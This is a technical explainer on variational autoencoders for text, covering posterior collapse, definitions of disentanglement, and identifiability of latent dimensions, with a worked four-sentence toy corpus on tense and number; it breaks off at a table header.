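# Identifiability of latent factors in variational autoencoders for text, and how to tell whether a dimension encodes one linguistic property

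## Variational autoencoders for sentences

A variational autoencoder (VAE) for text pairs an encoder network, which compresses a sentence into a short vector of numbers, with a decoder network, which rebuilds the sentence from that vector. The vector is the sentence's latent code, and each of its coordinates is a dimension. Researchers have used such models since 2015 to study and edit sentences, and many report that one dimension, or one region of the space of codes, encodes tense, sentiment or a semantic role such as the agent of an action. Whether the training data can support such a claim is a question of identifiability. A quantity in a model is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the dimensions. For text VAEs, identifiability depends on the distribution the model assumes for the codes, the shape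 of the encoder's output, and the way the decoder produces words.

### The model and its training objective

The VAE comes from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), whose experiments used images of digits and faces. The VAE assumes that some process generates each observation $x$ (here, a sentence) by drawing a vector $z$ from a fixed distribution, the prior, and then drawing $x$ from a distribution that depends on $z$. The usual prior is the standard normal, $p(z)=\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, in which the dimensions are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes leaves this prior unchanged. A neural network with weights $\theta$, called the decoder, supplies the second distribution, $p_\theta(x\mid z)$.

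Inferring a sentence's code requires the posterior, the distribution of $z$ given $x$. The exact posterior involves an integral over all possible codes, which is intractable for a neural decoder, so a second network, the encoder, outputs an approximation $q_\phi(z\mid x)$, which papers on VAEs usually call "the posterior". Kingma and Welling made it a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix. For each sentence, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every dimension $j$, but no correlations between dimensions. They called the diagonal form a simplifying choice and said that the method does not depend on it. Unlike the prior, a diagonal posterior depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

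A sentence thus has two kinds of code. The mean code is the vector $\mu$ at the centre of its posterior. A sampled code is a random draw from that posterior, $z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ comes from a standard normal. Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness outside the network, so gradient descent can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The decoder receives sampled codes during training, but researchers often use mean codes to analyse a finished model.

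Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the corpus:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part, reconstruction, is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original sentence from a sampled code. The second part, the KL term, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. $\mathcal{L}(x)$ cannot exceed $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of the sentence under the whole model, and the gap between them is the divergence of the encoder's approximation from the exact posterior. Raising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore improves the fit to the data, the approximation, or both.

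For Gaussians the KL term has a closed form. In one dimension, the average of $\log q$ under the posterior is $-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\tfrac12(1+\log\sigma^2)$, and the average of $\log p$ is $-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. Subtracting leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\right).$$

Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the formula step by step, first for one dimension and then for a diagonal covariance, where the total is the sum over dimensions. The KL term is large when the mean is far from zero. It is also large when $\sigma$ is very small, because $-\log\sigma^2$ grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. It is zero only when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and a dimension with those values for every sentence carries no information. The KL term averaged over the corpus is an upper limit on the information the code carries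 about the sentence.

### A corpus of four sentences

A corpus of four equally frequent sentences illustrates these quantities. The process that generates each sentence draws two independent standard normal variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The sign of $z_1$ determines the tense, and the sign of $z_2$ determines whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Sentence | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
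| The dog barks | negative (present) | negative (singular) | 1/4 |
| The dog barked | positive (past) | negative (singular) | 1/4 |
| The dogs bark | negative (present) | positive (plural) | 1/4 |
| The dogs barked | positive (past) | positive (plural) | 1/4 |

The factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ are variables in the process assumed to have generated the sentences. Tense and number are properties, which are labels that a person or a parser can read off a sentence. In this corpus, each property matches one factor by construction. A VAE is trained only on the sentences, so its own two dimensions may not match $z_1$ and $z_2$.

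Suppose for now that they do. The exact posterior for "The dogs barked" is then the standard normal restricted to the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. Each coordinate there has a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. The encoder outputs a Gaussian, so it can only approximate this posterior. Suppose it outputs $\mu=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.6$ in both dimensions, with the signs of the means flipped as needed for the other three sentences. The KL term is $\tfrac12(0.64+0.36-1-\ln 0.36)\approx 0.51$ nats per dimension, or 1.02 in all (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms; one bit is 0.69 nats). Telling four equally likely sentences apart takes $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ nats, so this code cannot fully determine the sentence.

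The shortfall shows up in the sampled codes. The mean code always lies in the correct quadrant, so its sign always gives the correct tense. A sampled code falls outside the correct quadrant about 17% of the time. In each dimension it has the wrong sign about 9% of the time, so someone reading tense from it would be wrong about that often.

### Why the decoder can do without the code

Most text decoders are autoregressive: they produce a sentence one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it as well as on the code,

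$$p_\theta(x\mid z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},z).$$

Without $z$ on the right-hand side, the decoder is an ordinary language model, which can already be a good one. It can model the four-sentence corpus perfectly. After "The", it gives "dog" and "dogs" probability 1/2 each. After "dog", it splits evenly between "barks" and "barked", and after "dogs", between "bark" and "barked", so it gets the verb's agreement right from the noun alone. Every sentence receives probability 1/4, the KL term is zero, and the objective is $-\ln 4\approx -1.39$, the highest average that any model can reach on this corpus. The encoder with $\mu=\pm0.8$ and $\sigma=0.6$ does slightly worse even with the best possible decoder. Its objective is about $-1.46$, which is a reconstruction term of $-0.44$ minus a KL term of $1.02$.

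This outcome is called posterior collapse: the posterior equals the prior, and the code contains no information about the sentence. Real text has regularities that are harder to predict from the preceding words, so a code is more useful there, but there is still pressure toward collapse.

Work on sentence VAEs descends from *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015). Its encoder and decoder were single-layer LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word and carry a running state, and its prior and posterior were diagonal Gaussians. The plain model suffered posterior collapse in almost every training run, so Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that starts at zero and rises to one, so that the model is not penalized for storing information in the code early in training. Word dropout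 replaces some of the preceding words in the decoder's input with a generic "unknown" token, which makes the code more useful for predicting the next word.

With both remedies, the VAE reached a test loss of 101 on the Penn Treebank (a standard corpus of news text), of which the KL term made up only 2. A comparable language model without a code reached 100. When Bowman and colleagues hid all the preceding words from the decoder, the KL term rose to 15 and the VAE had a lower loss than a language model with the same restriction, 125 compared with 135. So the code can hold a fair amount of information about a sentence, but an LSTM decoder with access to the earlier words leaves most of that capacity unused. Ten years later, *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) still described collapse as a well-known challenge for autoregressive decoders. Its model's decoder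 produces all words in parallel, and the codes capture the sequential structure.

### Moving between sentences

The 2015 paper became famous for interpolation, which means decoding at points along the straight line between two codes. Bowman and colleagues first tried this with a plain autoencoder, which has no prior and no KL term. Between a sentence about buying groceries and one about horses, it produced strings such as "horses the favorite any animal". Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, reprints this path as an example of the VAE's smoothness, but in the original it illustrates the plain autoencoder's failure. The VAE's paths, between random points in its latent space, consisted of grammatical sentences. One went from "he was silent for a long moment" through "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn".

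The training objective requires the decoder to produce plausible sentences almost everywhere in the latent space, because each posterior has some width and the KL term pulls all posteriors towards the same prior, so the codes fill the space. But it does not follow that any one direction encodes a single property, and the published paths through the space suggest caution. In one of them, a single step from "i don't want to be with you" to "she didn't want to be with him" changes the subject, the object and the tense together.

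Bowman and colleagues found that the codes contained mostly syntactic information, such as the number of words and their parts of speech, along with some topic information. Sentences with similar syntax but opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar codes. The mean code of "we looked out at the setting sun" decoded to "they were laughing at the same time", which has the same length but a different meaning. The shorter "i went to the kitchen" was reconstructed exactly from its mean code, while sampled codes produced sentences like "i went to my apartment" and "i looked around the room".

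### Pretrained transformers as encoder and decoder

LSTMs trained from scratch were weak models of language, and from 2020 researchers replaced them with pretrained transformers. A transformer processes text through attention layers, where each position compares a query with the keys of other positions and takes in a weighted mixture of their values. *Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) joined two transformers of roughly 110 million parameters each, using BERT, which produces representations of text, as the encoder and GPT-2, which generates text, as the decoder. The researchers trained the pair on about two million Wikipedia sentences.

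GPT-2 was not built to receive a latent code, so Optimus adds two routes for passing $z$ to it. One adds a transformed copy of $z$ to the embedding of every input word. The other turns $z$ into an extra memory vector for each layer, which every position can attend to. When each route was used alone, the memory route worked much better, perhaps because it makes the code available at every layer. The final model uses both.

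To prevent collapse in Optimus, Li and colleagues repeatedly raised and reset the weight on the KL term, and set a threshold $\lambda$ below which reducing a dimension's KL no longer lowers the loss. On the Penn Treebank, Optimus had 32 active units, while an LSTM VAE with simple annealing had none. A unit is active if its mean code varies across sentences with a variance above 0.01. This count is easy to overinterpret, because the threshold lets every dimension hold a little information without penalty. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1.0 increased the estimated information in the code from 3.8 to 8.2, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.6 to 35.5. GPT-2's perplexity was 24.2, slightly worse than that of Optimus at the lower setting.

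Optimus also supports arithmetic on codes. Li and colleagues took the difference between the codes of "a girl makes a silly face" and "two soccer players are playing soccer" and added it to the code of "a girl poses for a picture". The decoder produced "two soccer players are at a soccer game". They observe that the subject changed from singular to plural and the topic from daily life to sport. Adding one vector changed both properties, as expected, since the first two sentences differ in both.

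*LlaMaVAE* (Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) scaled the design up. Its encoder is sentence-T5, a model for sentence representations, and its decoder is the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with its hidden layers frozen. A small network expands a 768-dimensional code into additional keys and values for every attention layer. With the full KL weight, LlaMaVAE reconstructed Wikipedia sentences with a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap, at most 1) of 0.75, against 0.54 for Optimus. The higher score means that the code preserves more of the sentence, but BLEU does not measure how that information is arranged among the code's dimensions.

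### Text VAEs in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work uses the VAE as a component of a larger generator, which does not require individual dimensions to be meaningful to a human reader. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into data by many small corrections, works most naturally on continuous vectors, and a VAE can supply them. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) first trains a text VAE and then trains a diffusion model to generate codes for the VAE's decoder. *TextLDM* (2026) does something similar with one vector per token, so there is no single code for the sentence. *LaDiR* (2025) compresses passages of reasoning into a few "thought tokens", with a fine-tuned language model as encoder and a frozen one as decoder. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) prioritizes a robust, smooth latent space because generation in that space depends on it.

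A smooth latent space also does not guarantee that meaning changes gradually. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) decoded the midpoints between the codes of pairs of texts and often obtained recognisable, locally coherent passages, but interpolating in a straight line did not reliably preserve what the texts were about.

The term "latent space" has also broadened. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026) uses it for the hidden states of language models, the activations that pass from layer to layer. An ordinary language model has no prior over those states and no KL penalty on them, so results about VAE codes do not automatically apply.

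Other researchers still build text VAEs to interpret and control language, and for this purpose the meaning of a dimension or region matters a great deal. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses them to manipulate semantic roles and, with the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B as decoder, to separate rules of inference. The survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) collects dozens of studies that look for sentiment, topic, syntax, semantic roles or patterns of reasoning in the latent spaces of VAEs and related models. Tense appears in two of its entries, both times with other properties, and the survey lists both as adding a classification objective to training, which means those models learned from labels as well as sentences.

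## What it means for one dimension to encode one property

"Dimension 3 encodes tense" is ambiguous. It may mean that a classifier can predict tense from dimension 3, that dimension 3 carries nothing else, or that no other dimension carries tense. It may also describe the decoder or the process that produced the text. Researchers call a code disentangled if it separates the factors behind the data, but *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) points out that the field has no agreed definition of disentanglement.

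### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, use three criteria. A code is modular if each dimension carries information about at most one property. It is compact if only one dimension carries information about each property. It is explicit if a simple model, usually a linear classifier, can predict every property's value from the code. Eastwood and Williams published nearly the same criteria in the same year as "disentanglement", "completeness" and "informativeness", and both sets of names are still in use.

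The four-sentence corpus is large enough to tell the criteria apart. Here are four possible codes for it, each with two dimensions:

| Code | The dog barks | The dog barked | The dogs bark | The dogs barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Doubled | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Single-line | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Rotated | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (2, 0) |

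Mutual information measures how much knowing a dimension's value reduces uncertainty about a property. Tense and number each have two equally frequent values in this corpus, so one bit of mutual information is enough to determine either property.

| Code | Dimension 1: bits about tense, number | Dimension 2: bits about tense, number | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | all three |
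| Doubled | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | modular only |
| Single-line | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | compact only |
| Rotated | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | explicit only |

The doubled code stores tense twice and drops number. The single-line code stores both properties in dimension 1, but in an order that a linear classifier can't separate. The best single cut-off for either property is right for three sentences out of four. In the rotated code, dimension 1 determines both properties when it is 2 or −2 and neither when it is 0, so it carries an average of half a bit about each property. A linear classifier still succeeds, because the sum of the two dimensions gives the tense and their difference gives the number.

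Explicitness can therefore fail in two ways. The doubled code contains no information about number. The single-line code determines both properties, and a rule with several cut-offs would recover them, but a linear classifier can't recover both. Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge that explicitness depends on the classifier used to read the code. They choose linear classifiers because the layers of a neural network begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs.

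Compactness is the disputed criterion. Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their definition of disentanglement. They give the example of an object's orientation, $\theta$. The pair $(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$ represents orientation better than $\theta$ alone because it gives 359° and 1° similar codes. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) also defines disentanglement by modularity and explicitness only. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of scoring methods, notes that a modular code is automatically compact if it represents every factor and has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors. Text VAEs usually have many more dimensions than labelled factors, so their codes can be modular without being compact.

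The choice has a large effect on published scores. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, built two ideal codes for a toy language of four letters with twenty values each. Giving each letter two dimensions instead of one cut one common score from 81 to 6 out of 100, while three other scores stayed at 100. Compactness does matter for editing text, because changing only dimension 1 of the doubled code can produce $(1,-1)$, which is not the code of any sentence, so the decoder's behavior on it is not guaranteed.

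### Prediction, use and correspondence

All three criteria concern the relation between codes and labels. A claim that a dimension encodes tense can mean any of the following:

- a probe can predict tense from the dimension;
- the decoder uses the dimension to express tense;
- the dimension corresponds to a factor in the process that produced the text.

A dimension can predict a property even if the decoder does not use the dimension to express it. Suppose "The dog barks" and "The dogs barked" each make up 40% of the corpus, and the other two sentences 10% each. A dimension that holds only number then predicts tense correctly 80% of the time and carries 0.28 bits of information about tense, even if the decoder uses the dimension only to choose the noun and make the verb agree. The KL threshold in Optimus also allows a little information that the decoder never uses.

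*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) defines a criterion for the decoder called restrictiveness, which requires that changing part of the code change only the matching factor in the output. The paper distinguishes this from modularity and compactness. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between modularity and the decoder's behavior in their toy language. They took the trained VAE that scored best on one measure of modularity and changed its four dimensions, one at a time, from their values in one code to their values in another. Only one dimension affected the output, and it changed only the first letter.

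A decoder can also use a dimension that does not correspond to a source factor. The original corpus, with its four equally frequent sentences, could come from a process that draws tense and number. It could equally well come from a process that draws number and a second variable, "match", which decides whether the sentence belongs to the pair "The dog barks" and "The dogs barked" or to the other pair. In that process, tense is a property but not a factor, because number and match together determine it. The first dimension of the matched code would still predict tense perfectly, and a decoder could still use it to set the tense. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) requires correspondence by defining a decoder as disentangled if varying one learned factor changes the output exactly as varying the corresponding source factors would. Checking this requires knowing the source factors, which is possible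 for synthetic text but not for a corpus of news or reviews.

There can also be more properties than factors. "The verb ends in -s" is a property, true only of "The dog barks". A dimension that encodes only this property carries 0.31 bits about tense and 0.31 about number, so it fails modularity if tense and number are the labels, even though it tracks a single property. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes the same situation in an electrical circuit. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all measurable, but two physical laws leave only two of them free to vary. A dimension that tracks voltage is correct even though current and resistance determine the voltage. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

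### Dimensions, groups and regions

Felhi defines disentanglement as a relation between concepts and "each dimension, or set of dimensions". A claim about a set is weaker than a claim about one dimension, because it holds however the dimensions within the set are mixed. The two dimensions of the rotated code together determine tense, though neither does so alone. Joshi and colleagues give an example where the voltage is the length of a two-dimensional vector, $V=\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}$, so recovering it requires both coordinates. Claims become weaker as the set grows. The whole code of a VAE that reconstructs sentences perfectly "encodes" every property of those sentences, so a useful claim about a set must also include what the set leaves out.

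Claims about regions can be even weaker. Any code that never gives a past-tense and a present-tense sentence the same vector has a region for the past tense. In the matched code, this region is a half-plane on one side of the vertical axis, and in the rotated code it is a half-plane on one side of a diagonal. In the single-line code, it consists of separate stretches around 2 and 4, with present-tense sentences at 1 and 3. Finding a region for a property is informative only if the region has a simple shape, so claims about regions also depend on explicitness.

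### Linguistic properties that fit the definitions badly

**Properties that some sentences lack.** Work on disentanglement usually assumes that the factors describe every item in the dataset. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. Every object in an image has a size, but some sentences have no adjective. In a second synthetic corpus by Zhang and colleagues, four of the sixteen simple sentence patterns have no adjective and four have two. One solution is to add "none" to the list of possible adjectives, but then the adjective dimension also carries information about sentence structure. Another is to claim only that the dimension encodes the adjective in sentences that have one, which leaves open what it does in the others.

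**Discrete properties in a continuous code.** In the process that generates the four-sentence corpus, only the sign of $z_1$ affects the tense, so a trained model could use the size of $z_1$ to encode something else. A property with three values, such as past, present and future, can lie along one dimension, but then picking out the present takes two cut-offs. Placing the three tenses at the corners of a triangle lets a single straight line separate each tense from the other two, but this takes two dimensions. Mercatali and Freitas (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, argue that most factors in text are discrete, and they give each latent variable exactly as many values as the property it should capture.

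Some properties, such as number, must be tied to a noun's position or role in the sentence. Mercatali and Freitas use dSentences, a corpus labelled for nine properties, with separate labels for subject number and object number. Zhang and colleagues treat "noun" as a single factor even though their sentences contain at least two nouns, and they suggest splitting it by position or grammatical role as future work. Splitting by position can give a different result from splitting by role. The first noun is the agent in "The cats chased the dog", but not in the passive "The dog was chased by the cats". From a corpus of active sentences, we therefore cannot tell whether a dimension encodes the number of the first noun or the number of the agent.

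English pronouns complicate this further because they mark both number and person. When Mercatali and Freitas varied the subject-number dimension of a continuous VAE, "we will not attend the party" became "he will not attend the party", which changes both. Their discrete model produced "i will not attend the party", which changes only number.

Linguistic properties can depend on each other. In an example from *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Yan, Kong and colleagues, 2024), reviewers call food "tasty" and films "thrilling", so a dimension that selects the word "tasty" encodes both sentiment and topic. The paper's style-transfer model, MATTE, lets content influence style and adds a separate variable for the part of style that content does not determine. This variable is a factor independent of topic, even though the property it helps determine, the choice of word,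 depends on topic.

When properties are dependent, a dimension that fully determines one cannot satisfy ordinary modularity, because it must also carry some information about the other, just as a banana-shaped fruit is likely to be yellow. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require only that the dimension give no further information about the other properties once its own property is known. The dimension for grammatical number in the uneven corpus passes this test because it has 0.28 bits of information about tense, but none once number is known. In place of compactness, they require that the rest of the code add no information about the property once the dimension is known. The doubled code meets this requirement for tense because its second copy is redundant, so meeting it does not guarantee that editing one dimension will be enough to change the property.

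### The definition by symmetry groups

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) bases its definition on transformations instead of factors. Its example is a grid world with one object that can move horizontally, move vertically and change colour. If the object steps off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one, so every change can be undone. These reversible transformations form a group, $G$. This group is a direct product of three subgroups, $G=G_x\times G_y\times G_c$, so changes from different subgroups can happen in any order with the same result.

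Let $f$ be the map from states of the world $w$ to codes. The representation is disentangled with respect to $G=G_1\times\dots\times G_n$ if the group also acts on the codes, with

$$f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ and } w,$$

and if the space of codes splits into subspaces $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ such that only $G_i$ affects $Z_i$. In other words, changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then making the corresponding change to the code.

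The four-sentence corpus has two such transformations, flipping the tense and flipping the number. In the matched code, flipping the tense reverses the sign of dimension 1 and leaves dimension 2 unchanged. In the rotated code, it turns $(z_1,z_2)$ into $(-z_2,-z_1)$, so both dimensions change. The rotated code still counts as disentangled under Higgins and colleagues' definition, because the two diagonals meet the definition and the subspaces do not have to line up with the axes. A subspace can also have several dimensions. Their definition therefore supports claims about directions or subspaces, but not the stronger claim that one dimension encodes tense.

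The definition also assumes that the subgroups have already been chosen. The group for the corpus splits into "flip tense" and "flip number", but it splits equally well into "flip tense" and "flip both". The second split corresponds to the process that draws number and match. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural splits exist and suggest that agents could discover the natural ones by acting in the world. Some groups do not split at all. Rotations in three dimensions, for example, give different results in different orders, so no representation can separate rotation about one axis from rotation about another.

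Applying this to text would require transformations that work on every sentence and can be undone. Deleting an adjective can't be undone, because the remaining sentence doesn't show which adjective was removed. Shifting the tense from past to present to future needs a rule for what follows the future, and wrapping around to the past, as the grid world does, would be arbitrary. Changing a review's topic from food to film can qualify if the underlying state records only that the reviewer is pleased, and the word "tasty" or "thrilling" is chosen when the sentence is generated. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that learning such a representation requires interaction with an environment. A corpus contains only sentences, not the transformations between them, so the closest substitute would be pairs of sentences from before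 and after a known edit.

### Should the factors be independent?

Under the most widely used definition, by Bengio and colleagues, a code must separate "distinct, independent and informative" factors. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*, note that the symmetry definition also treats factors as naturally independent, and that causal approaches drop this assumption. In one of their examples, the position of a shadow is a factor that depends on two others, the position of a light and the angle of a pendulum.

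The main argument for assuming independence is that it narrows the choice of axes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) considers the position of a ball on a field, which can be given by Cartesian coordinates or by a distance and an angle. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, independence favours the Cartesian coordinates. Without independence or another assumption in its place, the model is underdetermined.

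Some evidence from text also supports independence. Mercatali and Freitas penalised dependence between their discrete variables, and varying these one at a time separated eight of the nine properties in dSentences. A discrete VAE without such a penalty separated two. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because their model was also given the number of values each property can take.

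In the uneven version of the four-sentence corpus, with frequencies of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, tense and number are dependent, but number and match are independent, since 80% of singular sentences and 80% of plural sentences fall in the matching pair. A method that selects independent factors would therefore favor number and match over number and tense, and tense would depend on two dimensions. The grammar is the same as in the even corpus, but independence depends on how often people combine tenses and numbers, so it is a poor guide to which linguistic properties should have their own dimension.

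Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, propose a substitute that does not depend on frequencies. They require that a tiny change in content and a tiny change in style move the data in perpendicular directions, however strongly content and style are correlated. They prove that, given data from several domains whose styles differ enough, a model can recover content and style as two separate blocks. The theorem does not cover individual dimensions within a block. It also assumes data that can change by tiny amounts, as images can. Sentences change by whole words, so for text the condition would have to apply to something continuous, such as word embeddings or the decoder's probabilities.

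## Why sentences alone do not determine the latent axes

Every definition so far compares a code with labels or known factors. A VAE trained on plain sentences has neither, so its axes will match tense and number only if something in the sentences or the model favours those axes over others. The distribution of the sentences does not favour them, because with a standard normal prior and a flexible decoder, infinitely many sets of axes fit it equally well. Changing the shape of the prior does not remove this ambiguity.

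### What identifiability requires

Let $\theta$ stand for everything that specifies the model: the prior and the function that the decoder computes. Two networks with different weights that compute the same function count as the same $\theta$. The probability of a sentence is an average over all codes, $p_\theta(x)=\int p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p_\theta(z)\,dz$. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call the model identifiable if, for any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

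$$p_\theta(x)=p_{\theta'}(x)\ \text{ for every } x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta=\theta'.$$

When this holds, a model that fits the distribution of sentences perfectly also has the right prior, the right decoder and the right posterior for each sentence. When it fails, a perfect fit guarantees only the distribution of sentences. Khemakhem and colleagues call the other distributions that a VAE learns "quite meaningless" in general. (Some papers also use "non-identifiable" for a code that the decoder ignores, which is a different problem.)

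Identifiability is a property of the model, so neither a better training algorithm nor more data can make an unidentifiable model identifiable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated coin. A computer draws $z$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if $z$ is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings. The same mechanism chooses the tense in the four-sentence corpus. VAEs avoid this particular ambiguity by fixing the prior's mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1.

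Strict identifiability is more than most claims need, since it rarely matters whether tense is dimension 1 or dimension 7. Researchers therefore prove that a model is identifiable "up to" some set of transformations, which means that any two equally good models differ only by a transformation in that set. If $z$ and $\hat z$ are the codes of two such models, the common versions are these:

- **Up to permutation and one-dimensional maps.** Each dimension of $\hat z$ is an invertible function of a single dimension of $z$, so $\hat z_{\pi(k)}=g_k(z_k)$ for some reordering $\pi$. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use this as their definition of disentanglement.
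- **Up to a linear map.** The codes satisfy $\hat z=Az+c$ for an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $c$.
- **Up to blocks.** A group of dimensions in $\hat z$ is an invertible function of a group in $z$, and the dimensions within the group can mix freely. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) proves a result of this kind for a block that holds the content of an image.

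If the latent variables are discrete, the first version means reordering them and relabelling their values, as in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026). The choice of 0 or 1 for past tense is then arbitrary.

The claim that a particular dimension encodes tense requires the first version of identifiability. Identifiability up to a linear map is not enough, because a linear map can turn the matched code from the previous section into the rotated one, where no single dimension encodes tense. It would still support the claim that a linear classifier can predict tense from the whole code. Identifiability up to blocks supports a claim about one dimension only if tense has a block to itself. If a block holds both tense and number, it supports only a claim about the two together.

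Each $g_k$ is a continuous invertible function of one variable, so it either always rises or always falls, and a single cut-off between past and present remains a single cut-off. Some theorems give a weaker guarantee. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that in the simplest models that rely on changes in variance, one can recover only the squares of the latent variables. These would be useless in the four-sentence corpus, because $z_1^2$ contains no information about the sign of $z_1$.

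Even the first version does not establish which property the dimension encodes. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Its factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. Someone still has to compare a recovered factor with labelled sentences to learn whether it encodes tense or something else, such as the "match" variable of the previous section.

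### Rotating the four-sentence corpus

Take the process behind the corpus, in which the sign of $z_1$ gives the tense and the sign of $z_2$ gives the number, and define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

This turns the axes by 45 degrees. Each new variable is normal with mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2=1$. Their covariance is $(\mathbb{E}[z_2^2]-\mathbb{E}[z_1^2])/2=0$, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So $u$ has the same prior as $z$.

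The decoder has to change to compensate for the rotation $R$. Since $z_1=(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$, the new decoder produces the past tense when $u_1>u_2$ and a plural subject when $u_1+u_2>0$. Every $u$ then produces the same sentence as the $z$ it came from, and each sentence keeps its probability of 1/4. A neural decoder can often make this change without extra parameters. If the network begins by multiplying $z$ by a matrix $W$, it can multiply $u$ by $WR^{\top}$ instead. An autoregressive decoder can make the same substitution wherever it takes the latent code as input.

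The sign of $u_1$ predicts the tense with 75% accuracy. "The dogs barked" comes from positive $z_1$ and $z_2$, so its $u_1$ is always positive, and "The dog barks" comes from negative $z_1$ and $z_2$, so its $u_1$ is always negative. For the other two sentences, $z_1$ and $z_2$ have opposite signs, and $u_1$ is positive half the time. Guessing "past" whenever $u_1>0$ and "present" otherwise is therefore right for the first two sentences, which make up half the corpus, and for half of the rest. No other rule based on $u_1$ alone does better, because the past tense is likelier exactly when $u_1$ is positive. Guessing "plural" whenever $u_1>0$ is also right 75% of the time. The sign of $u_2$ also predicts each property with 75% accuracy, but a positive $u_2$ points to the present tense.

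The general case is a rotation by an angle $\alpha$ between 0 and 90 degrees, with $u_1=z_1\cos\alpha+z_2\sin\alpha$. The signs of $u_1$ and $z_1$ disagree only when the point $(z_1,z_2)$ lies between the line $z_1=0$ and the line $u_1=0$. These lines cross at the angle $\alpha$, so the region between them is a pair of opposite wedges that together take up $2\alpha$ of the full $2\pi$ radians. The standard normal is the same in every direction, so the probability of landing in the wedges is $2\alpha/2\pi$. With $\alpha$ in radians,

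$$P(\text{sign of }u_1\text{ gives the tense})=1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi},\qquad P(\text{sign of }u_1\text{ gives the number})=\frac12+\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

| Rotation | Tense from $u_1$ | Number from $u_1$ |
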